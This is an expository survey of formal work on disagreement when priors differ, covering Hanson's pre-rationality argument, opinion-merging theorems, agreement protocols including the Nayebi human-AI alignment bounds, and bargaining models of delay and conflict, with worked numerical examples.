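Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors without assuming the Harsanyi doctrine. He starts from the premise that priors have causes and that some causes discredit them. If you learned that you firmly believe fleas sing only because an experimenter had altered your brain, you would have good reason to drop the belief.

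Hanson also assumes that a party can have reasonable beliefs about which priors it and others might have received. Standard models cannot represent such beliefs, because each party's prior is the same in every state. He therefore builds a larger model in which a state specifies both what the world is like and which prior each party has. A pre-prior is a probability distribution over these larger states that represents what a party would believe before learning which prior it had. Different parties can have different pre-priors.

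The central premise is a consistency condition that Hanson calls pre-rationality. If a party starts from its pre-prior and learns which prior everyone received, it must arrive at the prior it received itself. For Ada, with pre-prior q and any event E, the condition is

q(E, given that Ada has prior p and Ben has prior r) = p(E)

Suppose Ada's prior puts the chance of a fault in the press at 20% and Ben's puts it at 80%. The condition requires Ada's pre-prior to put the chance at 20%, given the priors they actually have. If their priors had been swapped, Ada would have had the 80% one, so her pre-prior must put the chance at 80%, given a swap. She must therefore treat a swap as evidence of a fault.

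To see how strange this is, suppose that these two assignments are the only possible ones and are equally likely. Ada must then believe that she gets the low prior in 80% of the cases in which the press is sound, but in only 20% of those in which it is faulty. By the same reasoning, Ben must believe that he gets the high prior in 80% of the cases in which the press is faulty. So if the press is faulty, Ada gives the actual assignment a probability of 20%, while Ben gives it 80%. They disagree about where their priors came from as well as about the press. Each must also believe that, given their own prior, the other's prior provides no further information about the press.

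Hanson's remaining premise is about biology and culture. Under Mendel's laws, siblings have the same chance of inheriting a gene for optimism, and that chance doesn't depend on whether optimism is justified. If Ada accepts such an account of her prior, she must think a swap equally likely whether or not the press is faulty. Her pre-prior must then give a fault the same probability with or without the swap, so her prior and Ben's must agree about the press. Hanson makes a similar argument about culture, since standard accounts give little reason to think some children are much better than others at copying true beliefs from adults.

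People learn about genetics during their lives, so a party with no information could not use Mendel's laws. Hanson deals with this by applying the pre-rationality condition after the party has taken such background knowledge into account. He concludes that pre-rational parties who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior, but he doesn't say what that prior should be.

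### A robot whose optimism was set by chance

Wei Dai, who wrote two posts about Hanson's paper, tested the argument with a thought experiment about a robot. In the version in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a reply by the AI researcher Abram Demski, a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on other tosses. Suppose the robot gets 2/3 and learns how this was decided. Pre-rationality requires its pre-prior to give heads on those other tosses a probability of 2/3 if the programmer chose 2/3, and 1/3 if the programmer chose 1/3. But the programmer's toss is independent of the others, so the pre-prior should give heads the same probability in both cases. No pre-prior can satisfy both requirements.

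Dai argues that this robot need not satisfy the consistency condition. The robot breaks no law of probability, and Dai thinks it could satisfy the condition only by believing, falsely, that a rational process had produced its prior. Hanson replied that the condition doesn't require a rational creator, only that the robot consider the information in how it was made. On Demski's reading, Hanson would want the robot to correct for the coin toss once it knew about it. Dai also objected that Hanson doesn't explain how the robot should become pre-rational. Hanson answered that theorists can collect constraints on rationality one at a time, without first having a method for becoming fully rational. That is a fair defence of proposing a constraint, but it doesn't settle what new probability the robot should assign to heads.

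Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot but objects to the pre-prior. No actual reasoner has one, so it is unclear why a rule about pre-priors should persuade anybody. Demski would prefer a condition on the robot's ordinary prior. For instance, a designer could build a robot that repairs its beliefs when it sees evidence that a cosmic ray has altered its memory, and theorists could then ask what kind of prior makes such repairs possible.

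Removing the effects of chance may also improve accuracy only slightly. A commenter on Demski's post imagined that everyone rolls a die at birth for each proposition and sets its probability to a tenth of the result, so the average starting probability is 35%. If everyone moved to 35%, the average squared error would fall by only about 0.03, to 0.42 for a true proposition and 0.12 for a false one.

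The consistency condition is least plausible when some of an agent's possible makers are more competent than others. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a page on LessWrong, describes an AI whose optimism setting was chosen by a drunk programmer. At −100 the AI would expect disaster everywhere, and at +100 it would expect heaven. Now suppose a careful programmer set the AI to zero, but a drunk one nearly got the job and would have chosen +100. The AI can sensibly believe that the version of it made by the drunk programmer would have been wrong. Pre-rationality doesn't allow this, because if the AI supposes that it received the +100 prior, its pre-prior must agree with that prior.

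Twelve years after the paper appeared, Hanson restated the argument in a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He wrote that a pre-rational party with an unusual prior must believe "my prior had special origins", and that most people who hear the argument seem persuaded. The restatement keeps the pre-prior and the consistency condition, so it does not answer Demski's objection or Dai's. Its title is also too strong, since Hanson says in the post that the condition only usually favours common priors.

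Other critics deny that a prior's origins matter as much as Hanson thinks. Demski attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that every justification has to stop somewhere, so a bias in the process that produced a prior is not by itself a reason to abandon it. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce also resisted the idea that epistemology should centre on justifying the beliefs we already hold. However, Sterkenburg and a co-author argue that thoroughly rejecting this focus on pedigree also challenges prominent defences of subjective priors, so it doesn't straightforwardly help people who want to keep a personal prior.

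### Whether disagreements are honest

Cowen and Hanson leave open which differences in priors are rational and ask whether people meet their own standards of rationality. They call a disagreement dishonest, even if nobody is lying, when it arises mainly because people systematically violate standards that they profess and apply to others.

Honest truth-seekers with a common prior would not knowingly disagree, but people knowingly disagree all the time. Few of them seem to be lying about their opinions, and those who learn about Aumann's theorem go on disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson therefore attribute these disagreements to different priors. They think the most likely difference is that each person starts out believing she reasons better than others. Her opinion on a topic depends partly on chance influences, such as her mood or how she first heard about it, and she then keeps that opinion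 because she trusts her own reasoning more than other people's. They cite a survey of sociologists in which almost half expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

A self-favouring prior is odd because it depends on which person one happens to be, and that has no effect on how well anyone reasons. For example, John may believe that he reasons better than Mary, while accepting that if he had been Mary, he would have believed that Mary reasons better than John.

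People criticise self-favouring beliefs in others, for example when a school administrator favours his own son for an award or a judge hears a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson infer that most people disapprove of self-favouring priors but have them themselves, and don't notice because they deceive themselves. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest.

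The argument is weakest where it moves from these criticisms to a general standard for priors. Someone who objects to the administrator may think only that the evidence doesn't support his choice. She can condemn favouritism and still believe that two people may reasonably start with different views about God or free markets. Cowen and Hanson say that most people would need great effort to understand the competing positions on priors, so it is doubtful that people's everyday complaints commit them to any of them.

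### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether evidence always determines what it is rational to believe. Roger White and Richard Feldman have defended different versions of the Uniqueness Thesis, according to which two people with the same evidence cannot have different attitudes to a claim and both be fully rational. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one attitude rational.

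In Lederman's Bayesian version of uniqueness, every fully rational person updates the same prior on her total evidence. This is very close to the Harsanyi doctrine and faces an objection similar to Morris's. Scientists who have debated a theory for decades seem to have common knowledge of each other's opinions, as do jurors at the end of a long trial. If they still disagree, Aumann's theorem and uniqueness together seem to imply that some of them are irrational. But these people try as hard as humans can to assess their evidence, and if they aren't rational, it is unclear who is.

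Lederman defends uniqueness and the common prior in the same way. The scientists may all be updating correctly on the one rational prior without having common knowledge of what it is. Lederman adds that many people who reject uniqueness in general need a similar defence. They may still expect physicists with the same training to share a prior about physics, yet those physicists disagree too.

The objection still applies if Uniqueness only requires evidence to fix a range of probabilities, so that a rational juror's confidence in guilt might be a range from 60% to 80% rather than exactly 70%. Lederman shows that Aumann's theorem extends to such imprecise beliefs, so if the jurors' ranges are common knowledge, they must be the same.

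Permissivists can accept that Ada's and Ben's priors are both rational, but they then face Aaronson's question of why Ada should prefer her own. If she says hers is more likely to lead to the truth, she needs a reason to think so, and Hanson would ask what was special about its origins. If she says she needs no such reason, she has to explain why she would reject a prior that came from a brain experiment. Defenders of uniqueness avoid this problem, but they have no generally accepted rule for identifying the one rational prior outside simple cases such as dice and cards. Ada and Ben could both accept uniqueness and still each believe the other's prior is wrong.

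## Proofs about learning and conversation when priors differ

Ada and Ben may never settle whose prior is right, but they won't need to if enough evidence leads them to agree anyway. Savage hoped in 1954 that it would, and Liang's result shows that it does in a simple case where the reliability of the signals is known. Other theorists worked out when else evidence leads to agreement, and what parties with different priors can achieve by talking.

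### Merging of opinions

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two parties watch the same endless sequence of signals, and start out giving zero probability to the same events, their predictions about future signals merge. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, and both parties are certain in advance that this will happen.

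The condition applies to endless sequences as well as finite ones, which makes it stricter than it looks. Suppose Ada is certain that the lamp on their press lights up on 80% of starts in the long run, and Ben is certain that the figure is 70%. Neither can rule out any finite record, since luck could produce any number of lightings in a thousand starts. But each gives the other's long-run rate no chance, so they go on predicting different rates forever.

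A little doubt fixes this. If Ada gives the 80% rate a probability of 99% and the 70% rate 1%, and Ben does the reverse, the theorem applies and they will converge on whichever rate is correct. If the true rate is 80%, Ben will typically need about 360 starts to go from 1% confidence in it to 99%. The theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes.

A party that gives some probability to theories arbitrarily close to the truth, but none to the truth itself, can make predictions that diverge dramatically from those of someone who knows the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an example of this by the statistician David Freedman, in which there are infinitely many possible signals.

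The theorem is also only about predicting signals, and parties who agree about those can still disagree about whether the press is faulty.

### Doubt about what the signals mean

Suppose a sensor on the press reports "faulty" or "sound" each time the press starts. Ada and Ben both think there is a 90% chance that the reports are correct 70% of the time, and a 10% chance that someone wired the sensor backwards, so that the reports are correct only 30% of the time. As before, Ada's prior probability of a fault is 20% and Ben's is 80%.

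After an unlimited number of starts, 70% of the reports have been "faulty". Either the press is faulty and the sensor works, or the press is sound and the sensor is backwards. Both explanations predict a rate of exactly 70%, so further reports can't distinguish them. The likelihood ratio stays at 0.9/0.1, or 9. Ben's odds rise from 4 to 36, a probability of 97%, while Ada's rise from 1/4 to 9/4, a probability of 69%. If they had been sure the sensor worked, both would have approached 100%.

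With a 1% chance of bad wiring instead of 10%, they would end at 99.7% and 96%. But Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even very small doubts can prevent agreement. For any model in which the parties are sure what the signals mean, their proof constructs doubts, as small as one likes, that make both parties almost certain their beliefs will remain significantly different for ever. Each party is also almost certain that it will learn the truth, but doubts that the other will.

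To see how a tiny doubt can matter so much, suppose Ben expects a faulty press to produce "faulty" reports 70% of the time and a sound one 30%, while Ada expects 60% and 40%. Both allow a small chance that their figures are off. The rate settles at 70%, exactly what Ben expected from a faulty press, so he becomes practically certain of a fault. For Ada, the rate is 10 points from her prediction for a faulty press and 30 points from her prediction for a sound one. If she thinks an error three times as large is nine times less likely, her likelihood ratio is 9 and she again ends at 69%. Greater confidence in her figures doesn't change this result, because it makes both errors less likely in the same proportion.

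The result depends on how quickly her probabilities fall as the errors grow. Under a normal distribution, greater confidence makes the 30-point error far less likely than the 10-point one, so Ada also becomes certain of a fault. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in their main example, agreement is fragile if the parties' doubts have thick tails, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives if the tails are thin. The effect of a small doubt therefore depends on what the parties think about errors they hardly ever expect to see, which would be difficult to find out in practice.

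Agreement can be fragile even when the parties expect the same rate. Both can be nearly sure that the rate will be very close to 70% and still disagree about what each exact rate in that narrow range would imply. A short record isn't precise enough for this disagreement to matter. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when doubts are small, the parties' beliefs can come very close and stay close for a long time before the record becomes precise enough to make them diverge. Someone who studied the parties only while their beliefs were close would report that they had converged.

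Ada doubts even which way a signal points, much as the inspectors suspect their instruments after finding radioactive residue everywhere.

### Models built from different variables

Parties can also fail to merge because they pay attention to different things. Suppose Ada thinks that paper jams depend only on the weather, and Ben thinks that they depend only on the paper. In fact both matter, and the four combinations are equally common:

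| Chance of a jam | Thick paper | Thin paper |
|---|---|---|
| Humid day | 90% | 50% |
| Dry day | 50% | 10% |

After years of watching the same printing press, Ada has found that it jams on 70% of humid days and 30% of dry ones. Ben has found that it jams on 70% of days with thick paper and 30% of days with thin paper. On a humid day with thin paper, Ada therefore puts the chance of a jam at 70% and Ben puts it at 30%, although the true chance is 50%. Both are calibrated, which means that the press jams on 70% of the days when they forecast 70%, and on 30% of the days when they forecast 30%.

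Hearing Ben's number does not change Ada's view, because his number depends only on the paper, which she considers irrelevant. The merging theorem does not guarantee that they will agree either, because Ada has ruled out jam rates that vary with the paper, and Ben is certain that they do.

In 2020 the economists George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied how parties who reason from different, incomplete models learn from each other's beliefs. The parties often fail to reach common beliefs unless their models differ only trivially. If the models have enough in common, the parties reach similar beliefs, even if each model also has some strange features.

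### The distance between priors

When Ada and Ben have no more shared data to collect, they can still learn from each other's opinions. Aumann's theorem describes the outcome if they have a common prior, and Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* examines the case where they nearly have one.

When no single prior could have produced both Ada's posteriors and Ben's, Hellman takes the closest pair of priors such that one fits Ada's posteriors and the other fits Ben's. The prior distance is half the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the two priors' probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

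If Ada's and Ben's probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most the prior distance. When that distance is zero, the two probabilities must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem. In Gul's rain example, where no common prior fits, the prior distance is 1/22, so such probabilities can differ by at most about 4.5 percentage points.

The distance between priors also limits betting. If it is one in a billion, it can be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain more than $1 from a bet only if more than a billion dollars is at stake. A theorist who allows only small distances between priors can explain only small public disagreements, which weakens the common complaint that a theorist who gives up common priors could explain anything.

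Aumann's theorem can apply even to parties who started with different priors. In one of Hellman's examples, retold here with eight possible faults in the press, Ada gives faults 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and faults 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. Ben thinks each of faults 5 to 8 is three times as likely as each of faults 1 to 4. Ada then learns whether the fault is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and Ben learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Each now considers all the faults in the remaining group equally likely. They would hold the same beliefs if both had started by giving every fault a probability of 1/8, so the theorem applies to them. They had disagreed only about which group would contain the fault, and each has now learned which of their own groups does.

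More information can reduce the prior distance but never increase it. As a party's cells become smaller, its posteriors give the relative probabilities of fewer pairs of states, so more priors fit them. When everyone knows the true state, every prior fits. Hellman gives an upper limit on how many times the parties' cells can split before a common prior must exist.

Hellman and Samet (2012) show that whether a common prior restricts the parties' beliefs also depends on how their information is arranged. Suppose there are four states, Ada's information cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, and Ben's are {1}, {2,3} and {4}. Ada's beliefs give the odds of state 1 against state 2 and of state 3 against state 4, and Ben's give the odds of state 2 against state 3. Whatever these odds are, they can be chained together into a single prior that fits both parties' beliefs. The existence of a common prior therefore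 doesn't restrict their beliefs or show that they think alike.

If Ben also can't distinguish 1 from 4, the chain becomes a loop. A common prior then requires his odds between 1 and 4 to equal the product of the other three odds, which would usually be a coincidence if he and Ada formed their beliefs separately. The rain example is a loop of this kind. Hellman and Samet prove that most possible sets of posteriors fit a common prior when there are no loops, but few do when there are loops.

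Parties can sometimes discover by talking that they have no common prior. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet give a simple criterion that can reveal this from the probabilities that two parties repeatedly report to each other.

### Agreement from shared conditional beliefs

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior. They give each party a list of conditional beliefs, the probabilities it would hold after learning each of various facts, which can include facts it had thought impossible.

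Their example uses the four parts of the press. At first, Ada is certain that the failed part is in the front and considers parts 1 and 2 equally likely. Ben is certain that it is in the back and considers parts 3 and 4 equally likely. But Ben also knows that if he turned out to be wrong, he would consider parts 1 and 2 equally likely. So if both learn that the failed part is in the front, both give part 1 a probability of 50%.

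The theorem needs the lists to follow the ordinary rules for combining conditional probabilities, and it makes three further assumptions:

- Each party is certain of its own probabilities.
- If learning one fact would make a party certain of a narrower one, the narrower fact is also on its list.
- At the true state, the parties hold the same probabilities given the smallest fact that is true there and on both lists. This is local consistency.

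If the parties' probabilities for an event are then common certainty, those probabilities must be equal. Common certainty is defined like common knowledge, but with "is certain" in place of "knows".

The assumption about narrower facts rules out a disagreement that a common prior allows. Suppose Ada and Ben both start out certain that part 4 has failed. If Ada learned that it was part 2 or 3, she would become certain it was part 2. If Ben learned that it was not part 4, he would become certain it was part 3. Now suppose part 2 has in fact failed, Ada learns that it was part 2 or 3, and Ben learns that it was not part 4. It is then common certainty that Ada gives part 2 a probability of 100% and Ben gives it zero, although they started with identical probabilities. Adding the narrower facts to their lists shows that they had always disagreed about what to believe if part 2 or 3 had failed.

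Local consistency assumes most of what Aumann's proof needs from a common prior. The proof uses the shared prior only on the public set, the smallest set of states that splits no one's cells, and local consistency requires shared probabilities on a similar set. The parties can disagree about everything outside that set. But suppose Ada puts the chance of a fault at 20%, Ben puts it at 80%, and neither has private information. The only fact on both their lists is that the press is either faulty or sound. They disagree about the probabilities given that fact, so local consistency fails and the theorem does not apply.

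### Agreement from a track record

Ada and Ben could end their dispute about jams by comparing their past predictions with what happened. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure that does this. Their main example is a doctor working with a diagnostic program. The program has learned from more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

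Each day brings a new case. The program announces a probability, the doctor replies with another, and they take turns until two successive numbers are within ε of each other. They then see what happened.

Ordinary calibration is not enough to make this work, since Ada and Ben are both calibrated about jams and still disagree. Collina and colleagues require conversation calibration. Consider all the cases in which a conversation reached a certain round, one party had just said v′, and the other replied v. The average outcome in those cases must be v, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. As a formula, for every round and every pair of numbers v and v′,

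sum over those cases of (v − outcome) = 0

Suppose Ada opens with 70% on a humid day and Ben replies 30% because the paper is thin. The press jams half the time on humid days with thin paper, so Ben's reply fails the test. If he uses the record to correct his replies, he learns to answer 50% in this case and 90% when Ada says 70% and the paper is thick. His replies now match the true rates in all four situations, and if Ada is also conversation-calibrated, she repeats them. Ben can learn this without accepting that the weather affects jams, because he only has to notice that Ada's numbers help predict them.

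Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties are conversation-calibrated and there are enough days, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. The proof tracks the average squared error of their forecasts. When one party forecasts v′, the other replies v, and the outcomes in those cases average v, the reply's average squared error is lower by exactly (v − v′)². Ada's opening forecasts about jams have an average squared error of 0.21. Ben's corrected replies always differ from hers by 20 points, so their average squared error is 0.04 lower, at 0.17.

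If the parties are still more than ε apart on more than a fraction δ of the days, another round lowers the average squared error by more than δε². That error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below zero, so the parties need at most 1/(δε²) rounds. To agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of days, they need at most 1,000. Aaronson's bound for parties with a common prior has the same form and almost the same proof, but here real outcomes replace the shared prior.

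The final forecasts are also more accurate than either party's opening forecasts, and longer conversations bring larger gains. But the parties may not learn everything they could from each other. For example, Alice and Bob, with their two private coin tosses, would still agree on 50% immediately and stop.

In another version, each side names only the treatment it thinks best by the doctor's values, without stating any probabilities. They agree when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds however many outcomes are possible, or 100 instead of 1,000 in the example above. If the parties had to agree on a probability for each of d outcomes, the limit would be d/(ε²δ). The procedure also extends to groups, where one central party must be calibrated with everyone else and the others only with it.

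Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any forecasting program conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to, but they have to assume that the doctor is calibrated too. Conversation calibration is much less demanding than ideal Bayesian reasoning because it depends only on the last two numbers, not the whole conversation, but it still takes a long record to check. If both parties round to the nearest ten points, there are 121 possible pairs of numbers in each round, and the doctor can check her calibration for a pair only after it has come up many times. Experiments will have to determine whether people or language models come close enough to this standard.

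The guarantee requires a long series of cases whose outcomes the parties see. It holds however the cases arise, even if an opponent chooses them. But there can be no such series for whether one particular war will break out, or whether a new technology will cause a catastrophe that can happen only once. Collina and colleagues also give a guarantee for a single conversation, but it requires the parties to be Bayesians who share a correct prior.

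### Many questions and many parties

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication is needed for many parties, both people and AI systems, to agree on many tasks without a common prior. A task is an objective on which they should agree, such as honesty or privacy. There are N parties and M tasks, and each task has up to D possible states. The aim is for every pair of parties to be within ε of each other on every task, with a total probability of failure of at most δ.

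For each task, the parties first exchange estimates until some common prior fits all their posteriors. They then adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's procedure. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages, apart from a constant factor, is

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The term MN²D comes from reaching a common prior, and the remaining term comes from agreeing after that. Both can be very large. Thirty yes-or-no features give a task more than a billion states, and doubling the number of parties multiplies the remaining term by 128.

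Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which apply to the hardest cases even if the parties are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Here ν measures how far apart their priors are, and equals twice Hellman's distance when there are two parties.

| Conversations covered | Bits needed in the worst case, apart from a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the parties' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
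| Those that reach a common prior by making the parties' odds consistent, with a limit on how much each bit can reveal | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The bound for all conversations supports this only if the number of tasks is enormous, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. By this bound's formula, ten parties who want to agree within one percentage point on ten tasks need about 6,600 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The factor D in the last row is a bigger obstacle, because with a billion states even a modest difference in priors requires about a hundred million bits for each pair of parties on each task. But the bound in that row covers only one way of reaching agreement.

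The upper bound grows with the seventh power of the number of parties and the lower bound with the square, so they are further apart than Nayebi's description of them as closely matching might suggest. In a 2025 post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi argues that the number of objectives matters more than the number of parties, because people need AI systems to agree with them but not with each other.

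Limited computing power makes the guarantees far worse. Nayebi estimates that parties who have to imitate ideal Bayesians by sampling could need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits, even in an easy case with two parties, one task, a common prior and a tolerance of 50 percentage points. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so faster ones may exist. A lower bound shows that some of the difficulty is unavoidable for parties who learn about each other's priors only by sampling. If their priors differ only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they may need around a million samples to notice.

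### Why accept a constructed prior?

In slides for a June 2026 talk, Nayebi says the parties talk until their beliefs are "compatible with a common prior" and then condition on it. Ada already has her own prior, so she may ask why she should adopt one that an algorithm built.

If the constructed prior fits Ada's posteriors, it doesn't change what she believes now. In the example with eight faults, suppose she has learned that the fault is one of 1–3. Her own prior and the constructed one both make these three equally likely, and they will keep giving the same probabilities as she narrows the group down. They differ only in the probability they gave each group before she learned which one contained the fault.

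This difference affects the guarantee. Aaronson's procedure succeeds with probability 1 − δ under the constructed prior, which gives the group 5–8 a probability of 1/2. Ben's original prior gave that group 3/4, so under his prior the chance of failure could be 1.5 times δ. With other priors, the factor could be much larger.

The case where no common prior fits yet is harder. Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that, as long as the parties disagree, one of them will soon hear something surprising that splits one of its cells. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved this for two parties with a common prior, but it can fail without one. Suppose again that Ada puts the chance of a fault at 20%, Ben at 80%, and neither has any private information. Their announcements reveal nothing about the press, so no cell splits and no common prior ever fits. The upper bound therefore needs the further assumption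 that the parties have enough private information and that their messages reveal it. An earlier version of the proof, in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), refines the parties' information until any posteriors would fit a common prior, but Ada and Ben have no such information to share.

They could still settle on a compromise, such as the 50% halfway between them, which Hellman would call an almost common prior. Ada would then be acting on a number she thinks is wrong. Based on her estimate of 20%, she expects a squared error of 0.16 if she keeps her forecast and 0.25 if she moves to 50%. She might accept the larger error as part of a bargain with Ben to end a damaging quarrel, but she would not have learned anything from him.

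## Formal models of how belief differences cause conflict

Ada will accept a compromise with Ben only if it gives her at least as much as she expects from holding out. If both expect to do well by holding out, their expectations can add up to more than there is to share, in which case no compromise will satisfy both. Economists have explained strikes and lawsuits this way since the 1930s, and political scientists have also applied the explanation to wars. Formal models support it for some kinds of dispute and contradict it for others.

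### Waiting for the last day

Suppose a dealer offers to buy the broken press, and Ada and Ben must agree on how to split the money. The dealer will pay the full price, normalized to 1, if they agree today, or 0.9 if they agree tomorrow, and will then withdraw the offer. Each day the dealer asks one of them to propose a split, which the other can accept or refuse. Whoever proposes tomorrow can take all the money, because the other would get nothing by refusing. Ada and Ben each think they have a 70% chance of being the one asked tomorrow.

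Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to each of them. To settle today they would need 1.26 between them, and they have only 1. In general, agreement today fails when

discount factor × (Ada's chance of dictating terms + Ben's chance) > 1

The discount factor is the fraction of the pie that remains after a day's delay. The chance to propose represents any kind of bargaining power. In peace talks, for example, each side may expect the mediator's next plan to favour it.

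Yildiz proved in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that two parties agree at once if they will remain optimistic for long enough. One might infer from the two-day model that parties hold out longer the more optimistic they are and the longer they stay optimistic, but Yildiz's result shows that the inference about how long they stay optimistic is wrong.

To see why, give the dealer more patience. The price still falls by 10% a day, and each owner always expects a 70% chance of being asked. Working backwards from the last day gives the share of today's pie that the two would need between them to settle:

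| Days until the last day | What they need between them today | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | Wait |
| 2 | 1.13 | Wait |
| 3 | 1.02 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.92 | Agree |
| 5 | 0.93 | Agree |
| 6 | 0.93 | Agree |

With four days to go, both know that if they don't settle now, they will wait until the last day, when the pie will have shrunk to 0.66. Seventy per cent of that is 0.46, so each will accept 0.46 today. The proposer gains only the 0.08 left over after each gets 0.46. With five days to go, the owners still disagree about who will propose tomorrow, but only 0.08 of the pie depends on it instead of the whole pie, which is too little to justify a day's delay.

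The general proof uses the same step. Let δ be the discount factor, let S be the sum of what the two parties expect if they reach tomorrow without a deal, and let y be their optimism, the amount by which their chances of proposing add up to more than 1. If δS is at most 1, they agree today and the proposer gains 1 − δS. The sum of what they expected at the start of today was then

1 + y(1 − δS)

Suppose S is between 1 and 1/δ. The proposer's gain is then at most 1 − δ, and y is at most 1, so the new sum is at most 2 − δ. Since 2 − δ is never more than 1/δ, the parties would also have agreed the day before, and the day before that.

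The theorem assumes that each party's optimism is common knowledge and that neither changes its beliefs as it sees who gets to propose. It covers only optimism about shares in a future agreement, so someone who expects a better offer from an outsider may still wait for it, however long the other party stays optimistic.

It also depends on there being only two parties. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) shows that three or more parties who must all consent can delay agreement, however long the negotiation can last, if their optimism is extreme, meaning that y exceeds 1/δ. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, three parties who each gave themselves a 75% chance of proposing would pass this mark. Days on which they could agree alternate with stretches of waiting, because when a day approaches on which the proposer would keep a large share, everyone holds out for it. These delays destroy almost none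 of the pie if the parties can make offers in quick succession, but can destroy more than half of it if the gaps between offers are long.

The table also shows why so many negotiators settle at the last minute. With one, two or three days left, Ada and Ben wait for the deadline, and both know from the start that they will. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010), a review of this literature, estimates that such waiting can lose up to about half of the pie. The loss can be that large when each party is certain that it will dictate the final terms, because each will then wait if more than half of the pie will be left at the deadline.

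Such delay is wasteful even by the parties' own beliefs. With three days left, Ada and Ben each value waiting at 0.51. A binding contract that gives everything to whoever the dealer asks tomorrow would be worth 0.63 to each of them. Without the contract, whoever wasn't asked would refuse to give up everything and would wait for the last day.

### Waiting to be proved right

The immediate-agreement theorem fails when the parties learn. Ada believes that the dealer favours her, so she expects the coming days to show it and expects Ben to then accept her terms. Ben expects Ada to change her mind instead. Each is willing to bear the losses from a delay because each expects the other to be convinced by what happens during it.

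Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, modelled this with parties who treat their initial opinions like past observations. Suppose Ada starts as though she had seen the dealer ask her on seven days out of ten, and Ben as though he had seen the dealer ask him on seven out of ten. They update by adding each new day to the record. After t days, the amount by which their chances add up to more than 1 is

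4 / (10 + t)

It starts at 0.4 and falls quickly at first, then more slowly. This time the dealer sets no deadline, and each day of delay shrinks the pie by 1%.

Yildiz proved that there is a single date on which such parties settle, that they never settle earlier, and that both know the date from the start. For Ada and Ben, who start on day 0, it is day 7. They can't agree to the day 7 terms on day 0, because those terms will depend on whom the dealer asks in the meantime, and each expects that record to be in their own favour.

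Ada and Ben still disagree when they settle on day 7, when their estimates of their own chances add up to about 1.24. They settle because another day would change their opinions too little to justify its cost. For the same reason, stubborn parties can agree sooner than open-minded ones. If Ada and Ben had started with the same 70% estimates but as though they had seen a hundred days instead of ten, one more day would hardly have changed their opinions, and they would have settled immediately.

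Very patient parties can delay for any length of time, but because they are patient, they lose little from each day of delay. Yildiz calculates that about 17% of the pie can be lost in this model, much less than the half that can be lost with deadlines. The review also covers a model by the economist John Thanassoulis in which a seller and a buyer disagree about whether a second buyer exists, and each day without one makes both doubt it more. The two may settle sooner if the seller is more confident, because a nearly certain seller learns so slowly that the buyer gives up waiting.

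In Yildiz's models, how long two sides hold out depends less on the size of their disagreement than on whether they face a deadline or expect news that could change the other side's mind. A negotiation that lasts for months is therefore weaker evidence than observers may assume that both sides are wildly overconfident.

### Lawsuits

A court case is closer to the two-day model, because a judge's ruling ends the matter. Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000 and each side would spend $10,000 on a trial. The plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, and the defendant thinks she has a 40% chance. So she won't accept less than $60,000, and he won't pay more than $50,000. They go to trial because their estimates differ by 30 percentage points, which is more than their combined trial costs as a share of the award (20%).

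Court rules affect whether such a gap matters. If the judge can set an award in proportion to the strength of the case, the parties' estimates of the award are closer together than they would be if the winner took everything. Andreoni and Madoff, whose argument Yildiz reproduces, showed that under reasonable assumptions about optimism, any dispute that goes to trial under proportional awards would also go to trial under winner-take-all rules.

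Some parties who disagree about how the court will rule go to trial but agree in advance to limit the possible payments. For example, the defendant might agree to pay $90,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. After costs, the plaintiff then expects to receive $56,000 and the defendant expects to pay $52,000, so both prefer this to settling for $54,000 unless they are very averse to risk. Each expects to do slightly better on average in an ordinary trial, but the agreement protects them from its worst outcomes.

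Disputants settle more often when an arbitrator must choose one of their two final offers than when the arbitrator can impose any terms. Farber and Bazerman argued in 1989 that optimism alone can't explain this difference.

### When no peace terms satisfy both sides

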